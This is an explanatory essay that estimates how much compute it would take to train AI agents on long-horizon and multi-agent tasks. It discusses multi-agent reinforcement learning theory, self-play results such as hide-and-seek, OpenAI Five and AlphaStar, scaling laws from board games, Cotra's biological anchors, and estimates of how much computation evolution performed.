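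A factor of four is small when estimates of the compute needed differ by many orders of magnitude. But training against a league prepares an agent only for the strategies that the league's members discover. No one knows how many opponents it would take to cover the strategies used in negotiation, though three are enough for rock-paper-scissors.

### Joint actions

If n agents each choose from A actions, there are Aⁿ possible combinations at every step, or ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each. An algorithm that estimates a separate value for each combination needs more experience the more combinations there are. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem the curse of multiagents.

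The algorithm avoids the problem by having each agent store only one estimate of future reward for each state and learn which of its own ten actions work best there. Each agent treats the other agents' actions as an unpredictable influence on its results, and chooses its own actions by a method that works even if the others are working against it. The number of episodes needed then depends on the most actions any one agent has, which is ten, instead of on the ten billion combinations.

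The kind of equilibrium the agents reach depends on the game. In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning finds a Nash equilibrium. With more players and partly shared interests, finding one is PPAD-complete, which in practice means that no one knows a fast method that always works. In those games V-learning finds a weaker equilibrium, either correlated or coarse correlated. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, as a traffic light does to drivers, and no player gains by disobeying after seeing the recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal, though a player may sometimes gain by disobeying a recommendation it has seen.

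For the coarse version, Jin and colleagues prove an upper bound of roughly H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the size of the largest action set and ε the tolerated error. If each step's reward is at most 1 and the tolerated error is a tenth of the maximum total reward, this becomes 100H³SA. A negotiation of 10,000 steps would then need up to about 10¹⁴SA episodes. Agents may need far fewer episodes than this upper bound. But although the bound doesn't depend on the number of players, it is too large to show that agents could learn a long negotiation with a practical amount of compute.

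Later work extends these results and identifies a limit to them. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) adapts V-learning to agents that generalise across states instead of keeping a table. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) removes the exponential dependence on the number of agents when they must also guard against errors in their model of the world, given a simulator they can sample from. But *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-complete again if each player must follow one fixed rule that depends only on the current state. This holds even with two players who have two actions each, and even if only one player can influence the next state.

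In practice, game-playing systems avoid the exponential growth in joint actions. Each of the five heroes on an OpenAI Five team chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, so a team had more than 10¹⁹ combinations per step. OpenAI never enumerated these combinations, and instead gave each hero its own copy of the network, which chose only that hero's action.

Exploration can still make the compute needed grow exponentially with the number of agents. Leibo and colleagues note that useful complex behaviour rarely arises by chance, and that the odds fall exponentially when several agents have to find it together. Suppose a deal requires an unusual concession from every party in the same round, and each party independently makes one 1% of the time. With two parties, this happens about once in 10,000 rounds, and with five, about once in ten billion.

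### Opponents as a curriculum

Leibo and colleagues argue for this saving by imagining Go with only one player. A player who scores by surrounding territory soon learns to place stones all along the edge of the board, and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent whose stones get in the way, the game has occupied people for thousands of years. Designing enough good training tasks by hand is slow, a difficulty they call the "problem problem". Competing learners can supply some of these tasks without hand design, since each new strategy changes the task that the others face.

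The information limit from the previous section strengthens this argument, because a pass/fail result can carry the most information when the agent succeeds about half the time. An opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near half throughout training. A beginner therefore gets close to one bit per game from self-play, but would learn almost nothing from playing only experts, because it would lose nearly every game.

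The best-known demonstration is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), set in a simulated physical world. A team of one to three hiders played against a team of one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team earned a reward for using objects.

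After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began building shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and after another 10 million the hiders learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, though the researchers had expected no new strategies after the ramp locking. The hiders responded by locking up the boxes too.

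The default run took 132 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, over 34 hours to reach the stage where agents lock the ramps. With 1.6 million parameters, 8 FLOP per parameter per frame and about four agents, that is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. This estimate is probably too low, because the network applied the same weights to several objects at once. Even so, the agents needed little compute to learn a series of ways to use tools and counter each other's tool use, which no one had designed as lessons.

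There are good reasons to doubt that such a curriculum would continue all the way to human social skill. Leibo and colleagues say there is no guarantee that competition will keep producing new challenges, and give rock-paper-scissors as an example of a game where the curriculum can cycle through the same strategies. Baker and colleagues thought their agents would probably not get beyond the six stages, because the environment allows a limited number of strategies. When they varied the environment less during training, fewer stages appeared.

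The skills didn't transfer very well either. Baker and colleagues gave the agents five new tests in the same physical world, such as remembering a starting position or building a shelter around an object. Hide-and-seek training helped on three, mostly by a little. The agents did slightly worse at counting hidden objects than agents trained only to explore, and they learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch. If every new social skill needed its own hundred million episodes, the curriculum that comes from competition would save much less compute than it seems to.

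In StarCraft, self-play also runs into the problem of exploration. An agent that has become good with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft. It is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps needed to build and use them well, and an opponent with the same limits doesn't force it to learn. DeepMind therefore started AlphaStar from recordings of human games and kept rewarding or nudging it towards human strategies. In the simplified setup, an agent trained without any human data reached an Elo of only 149, on a scale where a player that never acts has 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent has 418. Self-play supplied opponents of the right strength but didn't solve exploration, at least within the 10 billion steps allowed.

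### The large game-playing runs

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar date from 2018 and 2019, which is old by the standards of AI training, but they remain useful because their developers documented them so well. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days spread over ten months and used about 770 petaFLOP/s-days (6.7 × 10²² FLOP), less than 3% of the compute for PaLM. Its network had about 159 million parameters, and a game lasted around 20,000 steps.

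The system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. But it supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it bought items according to hand-written scripts. The designers also rewarded intermediate achievements such as gathering resources, and found these rewards important for successful training, so even this system did not learn from its opponents alone.

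The headline figure includes the compute used while developing the system, when OpenAI changed the game version, the network and the rewards more than twenty times. OpenAI then trained a second agent from scratch using the final setup, which took two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days, a fifth of the original compute. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. A developer doing something for the first time should expect to need the larger amount.

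Early in training, making each batch of experience eight times larger made learning about 2.5 times faster, so reaching the same skill sooner took roughly three times the compute. Berner and colleagues suspected that larger batches would help more later, when the game becomes harder for the agent.

They also continued training the agent, which had a planning horizon of 3 minutes, with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. It won more often, with diminishing returns, so having opponents didn't stop a skilled agent from learning to plan further ahead. They did not try this with an agent starting from scratch.

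DeepMind trained the 12 agents in AlphaStar's league for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, or about 46 chip-years in total. Imitating human games had already put the agents above 84% of ranked players, and league training raised them above 99.8%. DeepMind did not simplify the game, but it limited how quickly the agents could act.

### What board games show about difficulty

These runs give one or two data points each, too few to show how compute grows as a game becomes harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this growth with Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using around 500 GPU-hours in all.

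Each increase of one in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about 7, and the compute needed to do any better than random play by about 4. Going from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 takes six such increases, so the compute needed for perfect play grew by a factor of about 118,000, while the longest possible game grew only from 9 moves to 81.

Longer games alone can hardly explain this growth. A larger board also has vastly more positions and more room for skill, and the gap between random and perfect play widens by about 500 Elo points with each increase in board size. This suggests that in the supply negotiation, a richer set of strategies might add more to the compute needed than a longer wait for the reward. However, perfect play is a very demanding standard, and a negotiator doesn't need to meet it.

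According to Jones's fitted curve, perfect play on a 9 × 9 board takes roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extended to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, the curve gives between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about as much as training PaLM took, or somewhat more. The curve predicted the larger boards in his study well from the smaller ones, but 19 × 19 is ten sizes beyond 9 × 9, which is a long extrapolation.

In Jones's experiments, Elo ratings on a given board size rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games out of three. Neumann and Gros found a weaker relationship in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. In both games, playing strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, compared with the power of about 1.3 that they calculate for Jones's results.

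To win 90% of games against a given opponent, an agent needs about 54 times the opponent's compute if the power is 0.55, but only about 5 times if it is 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why the powers differ, but suggest the choice of games or the shape of the networks as possible reasons. A power of 0.55 means a gain of about 220 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, close to what Zheng and colleagues later measured in StarPilot and Craftax, where agents play alone. Having an opponent does not seem to make agents improve more slowly or less regularly with compute, as long as players of the game can be clearly ranked from weak to strong.

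Elo ratings assume that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest. Jones notes that they give no information in rock-paper-scissors, because each strategy beats one and loses to another. A developer could use a lot of compute on a game of that kind and have no smooth curve relating performance to compute.

### Populations without a reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute tried a setting closer to natural evolution in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents, each with its own small neural network. The agents have to find food and water, and can attack one another. They receive no reward and do not learn during their lives. Those that gather enough resources reproduce, with random mutations in the offspring's network.

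John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, reports that one high-end GPU can run tens of thousands of these agents. A large population therefore need not take much compute if each agent is simple enough. In worlds where food lay far from water, agents with good enough senses evolved to make long journeys between the two. In small worlds this behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents or harmful mutations, while in large ones it was more stable. Bejjani and colleagues found that some behaviours appeared only when the world and population were large enough.

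Hide-and-seek had a similar threshold. Runs with batches of 32,000 or more reached the ramp-locking stage, while runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. The failure of a small experiment may therefore be weak evidence about a larger one, which makes it hard to estimate the compute needed by extrapolating from small runs. The Kempner team is now working on spreading its worlds over several GPUs. Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, says they don't yet know whether evolving something like an octopus would take a huge world or only a well-designed small one.

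### Language, reputation and mixed motives

Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, if a developer can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of the game in parallel. The supply negotiation is not zero-sum, because both companies gain from a contract and lose if talks collapse, though each wants the better price. An agent can't measure its progress by how often it beats copies of itself, since two copies might quickly agree on terms that a real supplier would refuse. Agents may also settle into an equilibrium that is poor for everybody. Dota 2 and hide-and-seek require cooperation, but only among teammates who share a reward.

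Practice partners are harder to provide when the task involves language. A negotiating partner has to make offers, excuses and threats that resemble what people would say, whereas a Hex opponent only has to make legal moves. Even in StarCraft, DeepMind worried that strategies learned through self-play might not work against humans, which is partly why it used human games.

Reputation extends the horizon beyond a single episode. A supplier who breaks a promise this year may lose next year's contract, and other customers may hear about it. Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar through an anonymous account, so its opponents didn't know whom they were playing. The researchers acknowledge that this didn't measure how well people could exploit it over repeated games. To learn to protect a reputation, an agent would have to practise with partners who remember it, which means simulating those partners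 and their dealings with one another over many negotiations instead of one.

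## The biological anchors estimates for long-horizon training

No one has trained an agent on episodes that last years of its own time, so any estimate of the compute required has to be extrapolated. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the history of this approach. Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a system with as much processing power as the brain, using quantities from biology that she called "biological anchors". Her estimate depends heavily on the length of the horizon.

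### The formula with numbers in it

Cotra estimates training compute as F × H × KPᵅ, where F is the compute per subjective second, H is the effective horizon, and KPᵅ is the number of horizons that a model with P parameters needs for training.

She used a central value of 10¹⁶ FLOP for F, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's.

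Cotra derived the model's parameter count, P, from F, the FLOP it performs per second. Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. To match human reading, speaking and reaction speeds, a model would need roughly 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

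In Cotra's formula, a model with P parameters needs KPᵅ horizons of training data. In a worked example, she used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ horizons, or roughly two per parameter. A model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many horizons and ten times the compute per subjective second, so total compute rises by a factor of about 63.

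With these values fixed, only H is left to vary:

| Effective horizon | F × H × KPᵅ | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1 hour | 10¹⁶ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 1 year | 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP |

An hour is 3,600 times as long as a second, and it takes exactly 3,600 times the compute.

In the one-year case, the agent would also need about 650 trillion years of experience. By Cotra's estimates, DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading. Even if the agent ran at 1,000 times human speed, finishing within a year would take 650 billion copies running in parallel.

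### Horizon classes and their weights

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered every value from one second to several years plausible. She divided the range into three classes and treated every tenfold stretch within a class as equally likely. She then weighed these against three other hypotheses about the compute needed with the algorithms of 2020:

| Hypothesis | Effective horizon | Median compute | Weight |
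|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Not specified | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Not specified | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more compute than any of these hypotheses predicts. The 10³⁸ FLOP figure is therefore the median of a scenario that Cotra weighted at 15%, not her central forecast. She called that scenario a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, and thought it about 80% likely that this much compute or less would be enough.

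Some summaries give different medians, of about 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP for the three horizon classes. The Alignment Newsletter warned that the draft's numbers were still changing, which may explain the difference. The draft also gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long class, but Cotra's stated median of one year and span of three orders of magnitude imply 12 days.

Her medians are lower than the formula's values for the middle of each class, by a factor of about 20 for short horizons and 2 for long ones. She drew each term from a wide distribution, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. A factor of 20 matters little because H is so uncertain.

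### Why the horizon might be years

Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from her view that a transformative system must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, is far less efficient than people, who can become professional StarCraft players after a few years of practice. Researchers had used SGD for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she doubted that they would soon hand-design a learning rule that matched human learning.

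Cotra expected them to need meta-learning, in which SGD trains a model that then learns new skills through its own internal process. In her view, natural selection did something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, shaping brains that learn well. A dog, for example, can learn to herd sheep or guide a blind person over several months. The average generation probably lasted months or years, so Cotra inferred that telling which of two similar models learns better might take about as long.

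Suppose a developer has two versions of the negotiating agent and wants to keep the one that adapts better to an unfamiliar industry. In the first week, both might follow the same textbook advice. If one takes six months to work out how steel buyers behave and the other never does, the developer needs six months of the agents' experience for one useful comparison.

But Cotra acknowledged that generation times may be a poor guide to how long such comparisons need to be. Natural selection acts on learning ability only through survival and reproduction, so its feedback takes a generation even if a well-designed test could measure the same ability in an afternoon.

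She also worked through a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She set H at one hour and assumed a network about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters and using 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price. Her printed calculation mistakenly uses 10¹¹ as the number of parameters, but the total is right for 3 billion. On this view, it was unsurprising that no one had built such a model by 2020, because it would have been expensive and not very valuable.

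The genome hypothesis keeps the horizon of years but assumes far fewer parameters. Evolution searched over genomes that specify how to grow a brain, and the human genome contains about 750 million bytes. With one parameter per byte, the median falls to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon class. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. By the same reasoning, the video-game learner would have cost only a little over $2 million, and she took the fact that it did not exist in 2020 as evidence against the hypothesis. She found the genome more useful as a hint that there may be relatively little to learn over horizons of years.

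### How much of the training needs a long horizon

A model has to learn many skills at once, and feedback on most of them comes quickly. Cotra thought that short-horizon training could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples include customer service. A call lasts minutes, but much of the training is spent learning to produce sensible English, which has a horizon closer to one word. Other jobs consist of fairly separate episodes. A venture capitalist assesses one company after another, though maintaining professional relationships takes longer.

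A long-horizon skill may need few examples if it is simple. Cotra imagined an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. The agent gets quick feedback on the hard part, learning to move, but needs 10,000 steps to check the easy part, learning to keep going left. If the hard part needs a million one-step data points and the easy part needs ten data points of 10,000 steps, the average horizon is only 1.1 steps.

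Even a small share of long data points raises the average length sharply. If 1% of the data points must last a year, the average is at least 3.65 days, and the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

Cotra also considered a pattern in which each horizon level takes a fixed fraction q of the data left over from shorter levels. The levels run from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the last. With q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million reaches the longest level, and the average horizon is 15 minutes. With q = 0.2, about 13% of the data reaches it, and the average is 4.4 years. Changing q from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore raises the compute needed by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra was very uncertain which pattern would hold, and thought differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over timelines among people she had talked to.

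Developers can also shorten the horizon by having people reward each sensible move, and they can train a small reward model to predict those judgments. If predicting approval takes a much smaller network than negotiating well, a modest number of human ratings could supply feedback for a very large number of moves.

Training can also take less compute when the agent acts only at the start. An agent that picks an investment might work for an hour, after which the simulation runs for several years to see how the investment performs. Cotra expected the environment to take much less compute to run than the agent. The reduction is smaller in the supply negotiation, because the agent has to respond throughout and the other negotiators in its environment may take as much compute as it does.

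She thought such methods would take years of engineering and were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She acknowledged that her model did not shift probability towards short horizons over time, as a more accurate one would.

The formula may also exaggerate the effect of H, because the data needed may include a fixed part as well as a part that grows with H, as in the digit-recognition experiment of Hilton and colleagues. Cotra's K reflects experience with existing models, many of them trained on short horizons, so it may include the fixed part, which the formula then multiplies by H. If the fixed part were 100 times the growing part at a horizon of one second, the total for a one-year horizon would fall from 2 × 10³⁸ to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. No one has measured this ratio for a task like negotiation.

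### Whether biology sets any limit

Cotra's argument relies on meta-learning only because she doubted that people could write a better learning rule themselves. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, supposes that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. They could then write the algorithm themselves and run it for the equivalent of one upbringing, about 10²⁴ FLOP on Cotra's estimate, instead of rediscovering it through trillions of years of practice. Byrnes considers it plausible, meaning a probability above 25%, that such a run would cost less than $10 million.

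Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis a weight of only 5%, partly because existing models need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also thought some well-funded company would probably have built a transformative system already if training one took so little compute. Byrnes replies that the data needs of neural networks are weak evidence of how much data a different algorithm would need, and that companies can't use an algorithm no one has discovered.

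He also objects to Cotra's extra factor of about 1,000, which she added because human technology tends to be less efficient than biology. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already describes a computer imitating a brain, so in his view the extra factor counts the same inefficiency twice. Running the algorithm directly should take less compute than simulating the neurons that carry it out. For example, one line of code that computes a sine wave might replace 30 neurons that produce a steady rhythm.

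Byrnes adopts his assumptions for the sake of argument and doesn't fully believe them, so his post shows how much such a discovery would matter but doesn't show that one is likely. A newborn's brain may also start with a good deal of useful structure that developers would have to build in or train. Cotra's examples are an intuitive grasp of physics and language. But if anyone did find such an algorithm, the long-horizon estimate would no longer apply, because it assumes that efficient learning has to emerge through SGD.

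Vanessa Kosoy has questioned whether the anchors set any bound on the compute needed. They would set an upper bound if researchers always found the best algorithm for the compute they had, because researchers would then match the brain by the time they had as much compute as biology used. But Cotra puts most of her weight on hypotheses about training a brain-sized neural network with modern algorithms, and biology doesn't show how much compute that takes. Such a network might stop improving well short of human ability, and the algorithms that replaced it might have completely different compute requirements.

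Defenders of the framework reply that it only requires a probability distribution over the compute needed, so a sceptic can put more weight on very large amounts. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it doesn't support any particular figure. The long-horizon median still depends on K and α holding for networks far larger than those Cotra extrapolated from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He expected new ideas to change what was possible in ways that a steady rate of efficiency gains could not capture, much as people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. According to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky did offer an anchor somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from its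 experience. On Cotra's figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. His position is therefore a reason to distrust the figure of 10³⁸ FLOP, but it gives hardly any guidance on what should replace it.

### How the estimate has aged

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that her original calculation gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She had since moved her median to 2040.

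A reader commenting on the update argued that the brain is a poor guide to the best model size. An animal can't easily double its experience, because it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains that learn from little data, while a developer can train a smaller network on more data. In Cotra's formula, making the network ten times smaller cuts compute by a factor of 63 at any horizon, though the extra data would offset some of the saving.

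In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reviewed the forecast after six years. He judged most of its assumptions sound but its date about twenty years too late, mainly because effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had based it mainly on one study of image classifiers and said it was the part she had spent the least time on.

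This correction brings the forecast date forward but doesn't change the 2020 compute requirement. Even if Cotra had predicted the growth of effective compute perfectly, her long-horizon median would still have been 10³⁸ FLOP.

Alexander also argues that the horizon has turned out to matter little, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. That is true of the median date, but the short-horizon and long-horizon classes are seven orders of magnitude apart. The horizon looks unimportant only if growth stays very fast, since effective compute takes almost seven years to cover that gap at 10.7-fold growth a year and between twelve and thirteen years at 3.6-fold.

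Alexander finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to predict that the date would come sooner than Cotra estimated, whether through deep learning or something else.

### What experience has tested

Software is the best test so far of Cotra's suggestion that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI time horizons on easily checked software tasks are around 20 times those on METR's test suite, and plausibly well over 100 times. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. Time horizons are shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite. AI systems therefore do best where quick feedback is easiest to provide.

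Alexander instead argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems already manage most tasks that take people seconds and are still not generally as capable as humans. But METR's time horizon is a different quantity from Cotra's H. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, about 10³¹ FLOP of training with quick feedback would produce a transformative model. A smaller model that handles short tasks but is less capable than humans is consistent with that. If training with quick feedback produces a model that can do day-long tasks, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

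He also doubts that human-level AI needs a horizon of years, since most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. For example, a company can complete a long project even if its staff keep changing. This is a good reason to think a useful system need not carry out a single plan for several years. But new employees arrive already able to learn an unfamiliar job within months, an ability Cotra thought might need long-horizon training. Success on self-contained software tasks doesn't show whether a model trained on short horizons can learn that way when feedback is slow and the people it deals with are adapting to it.

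## How much computation evolution used

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced creatures that plan years ahead and work out each other's intentions. Cotra suggests that people slightly more intelligent than their peers could win more allies and deceive more enemies, and that this set off an arms race in intelligence.

If a developer could repeat everything evolution did, that much compute would be enough to reproduce its results, and a better method would need less, so forecasters treat evolution's total as a ceiling. Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that human-designed networks and training algorithms, starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen neurons, are about as efficient as natural selection.

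The reasoning is older than her report. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace it to Hans Moravec, who compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it. They separate two conclusions drawn from this: that engineers can probably find some route to intelligence, since evolution found one blindly, and that running an evolutionary algorithm on a big enough computer would work. Only the second depends on how much computation evolution used.

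### Old skills and recent ones

Moravec's paradox is that computers do well at things people find hard, such as algebra, and badly at things a small child does easily. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, applies it to agency in *Questions about the Future of AI* (2025). Animals' ability to pursue goals coherently in changing surroundings evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but language and abstract reasoning evolved over at most hundreds of thousands. Patel therefore found it unsurprising that expert-level AI mathematicians had arrived before an AI that could play, without practice, a video game made for 10-year-olds. If he is right, planning and dealing with rivals will be among the skills that take the most compute to reproduce.

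Patel also gives the rebuttal that AI acquires skills in the order in which training data is available. Language and coding came early because the internet is full of text and code. Although evolution worked on walking for over 250 million years, robots from the company Unitree walk very well because simulators provide plenty of practice.

The rebuttal looks stronger if we count operations instead of years. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at fewer than 10 million. At Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 10 million people over 300,000 years perform about 10³⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 language model, on about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 became fluent with about ten orders of magnitude less computation than human brains performed while language was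 evolving.

This shows that the age of a skill is a poor guide to the compute needed to copy it from good records. It doesn't show that a network could have invented language with so little compute, because GPT-4 learned from text that people had already written. Good records are much scarcer for the months-long supply negotiation.

### Multiplying time by nervous systems

Cotra's estimate is the time since the first neurons, multiplied by the computation that all nervous systems perform at a given moment.

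Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.

To estimate how much computation was happening at any moment, Cotra starts with nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive today. A worm of the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each nematode performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. For 10²¹ nematodes, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

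Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, so human brains now do nearly as much as the worms. But humans were rare or absent for almost all of the period, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now. Cotra therefore treats a nematode as the average ancestor:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The population term is meant to cover every animal alive, including each creature's rivals, predators and prey. The total therefore already includes the factor for other agents in the identity for training compute.

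The estimate of the time since the first neurons is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of three, and the estimate of the number of worms could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The conversion from nerve activity to FLOP adds far more uncertainty. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the human brain range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a span of more than nine orders of magnitude. If the conversion is equally uncertain for worms, evolution's total could be anywhere from 10³⁸ to nearly 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

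Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate shows the same sensitivity. They counted neurons instead of animals. About 10¹⁹ insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), have 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to include all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a standard model of its electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the standard one, while a model that treats groups of neurons together might take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

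"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" concludes that simulating a billion years of evolution would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, assuming the run must finish in one year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end seems to be a mistake, since the paper's own inputs give a minimum of 10³⁴ FLOP/s, or 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

With the simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives a ceiling of 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's. Cotra counts nematodes with roughly 300 neurons each, or about 3 × 10²³ neurons in total, around 30 times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. She also allows about 30 times less computation per neuron and rounds the time down to a third of theirs. None of these choices is unreasonable, and together they account for the difference.

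### Proposed corrections

Cotra notes that her total leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and that for ancestors with only a few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She didn't correct for either, or for ways to improve on natural selection, which would lower the total, and called this "an easy fudge". She also noticed that a large downward correction would have put the evolution anchor below her long-horizon estimate of 10³⁸ FLOP. That would have been odd, because the anchor is supposed to describe a world in which training algorithms work less well.

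Ahuja and Schmidt collected other people's criticisms and worked out how far each would move the total. They did this part-time over two months and posted the result as an unpolished draft.

| Correction | Size | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| Add a simulated environment | 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Add bodies that link brains to the environment | Upwards, no figure | No figure |
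| Count the range of brain designs evolution searched | Upwards, no figure | No figure |
| Simulate every atom | Replaces the estimate | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |
| Use the Earth's energy supply and the physical limit on computing | Replaces the estimate | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Use the energy supply and the efficiency of a human body | Replaces the estimate | At most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| Use the energy supply and the efficiency of a human brain | Replaces the estimate | At most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
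| Allow for luck in the Earth's history | Up to 6 orders of magnitude | 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP |

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that these corrections concern different questions. The energy estimates are about how much computation evolution performed, while the environment and the atoms matter only for repeating the process on a computer. A ceiling on training compute has to estimate the computation needed to repeat evolution, but Cotra's figure is mostly an estimate of what evolution performed.

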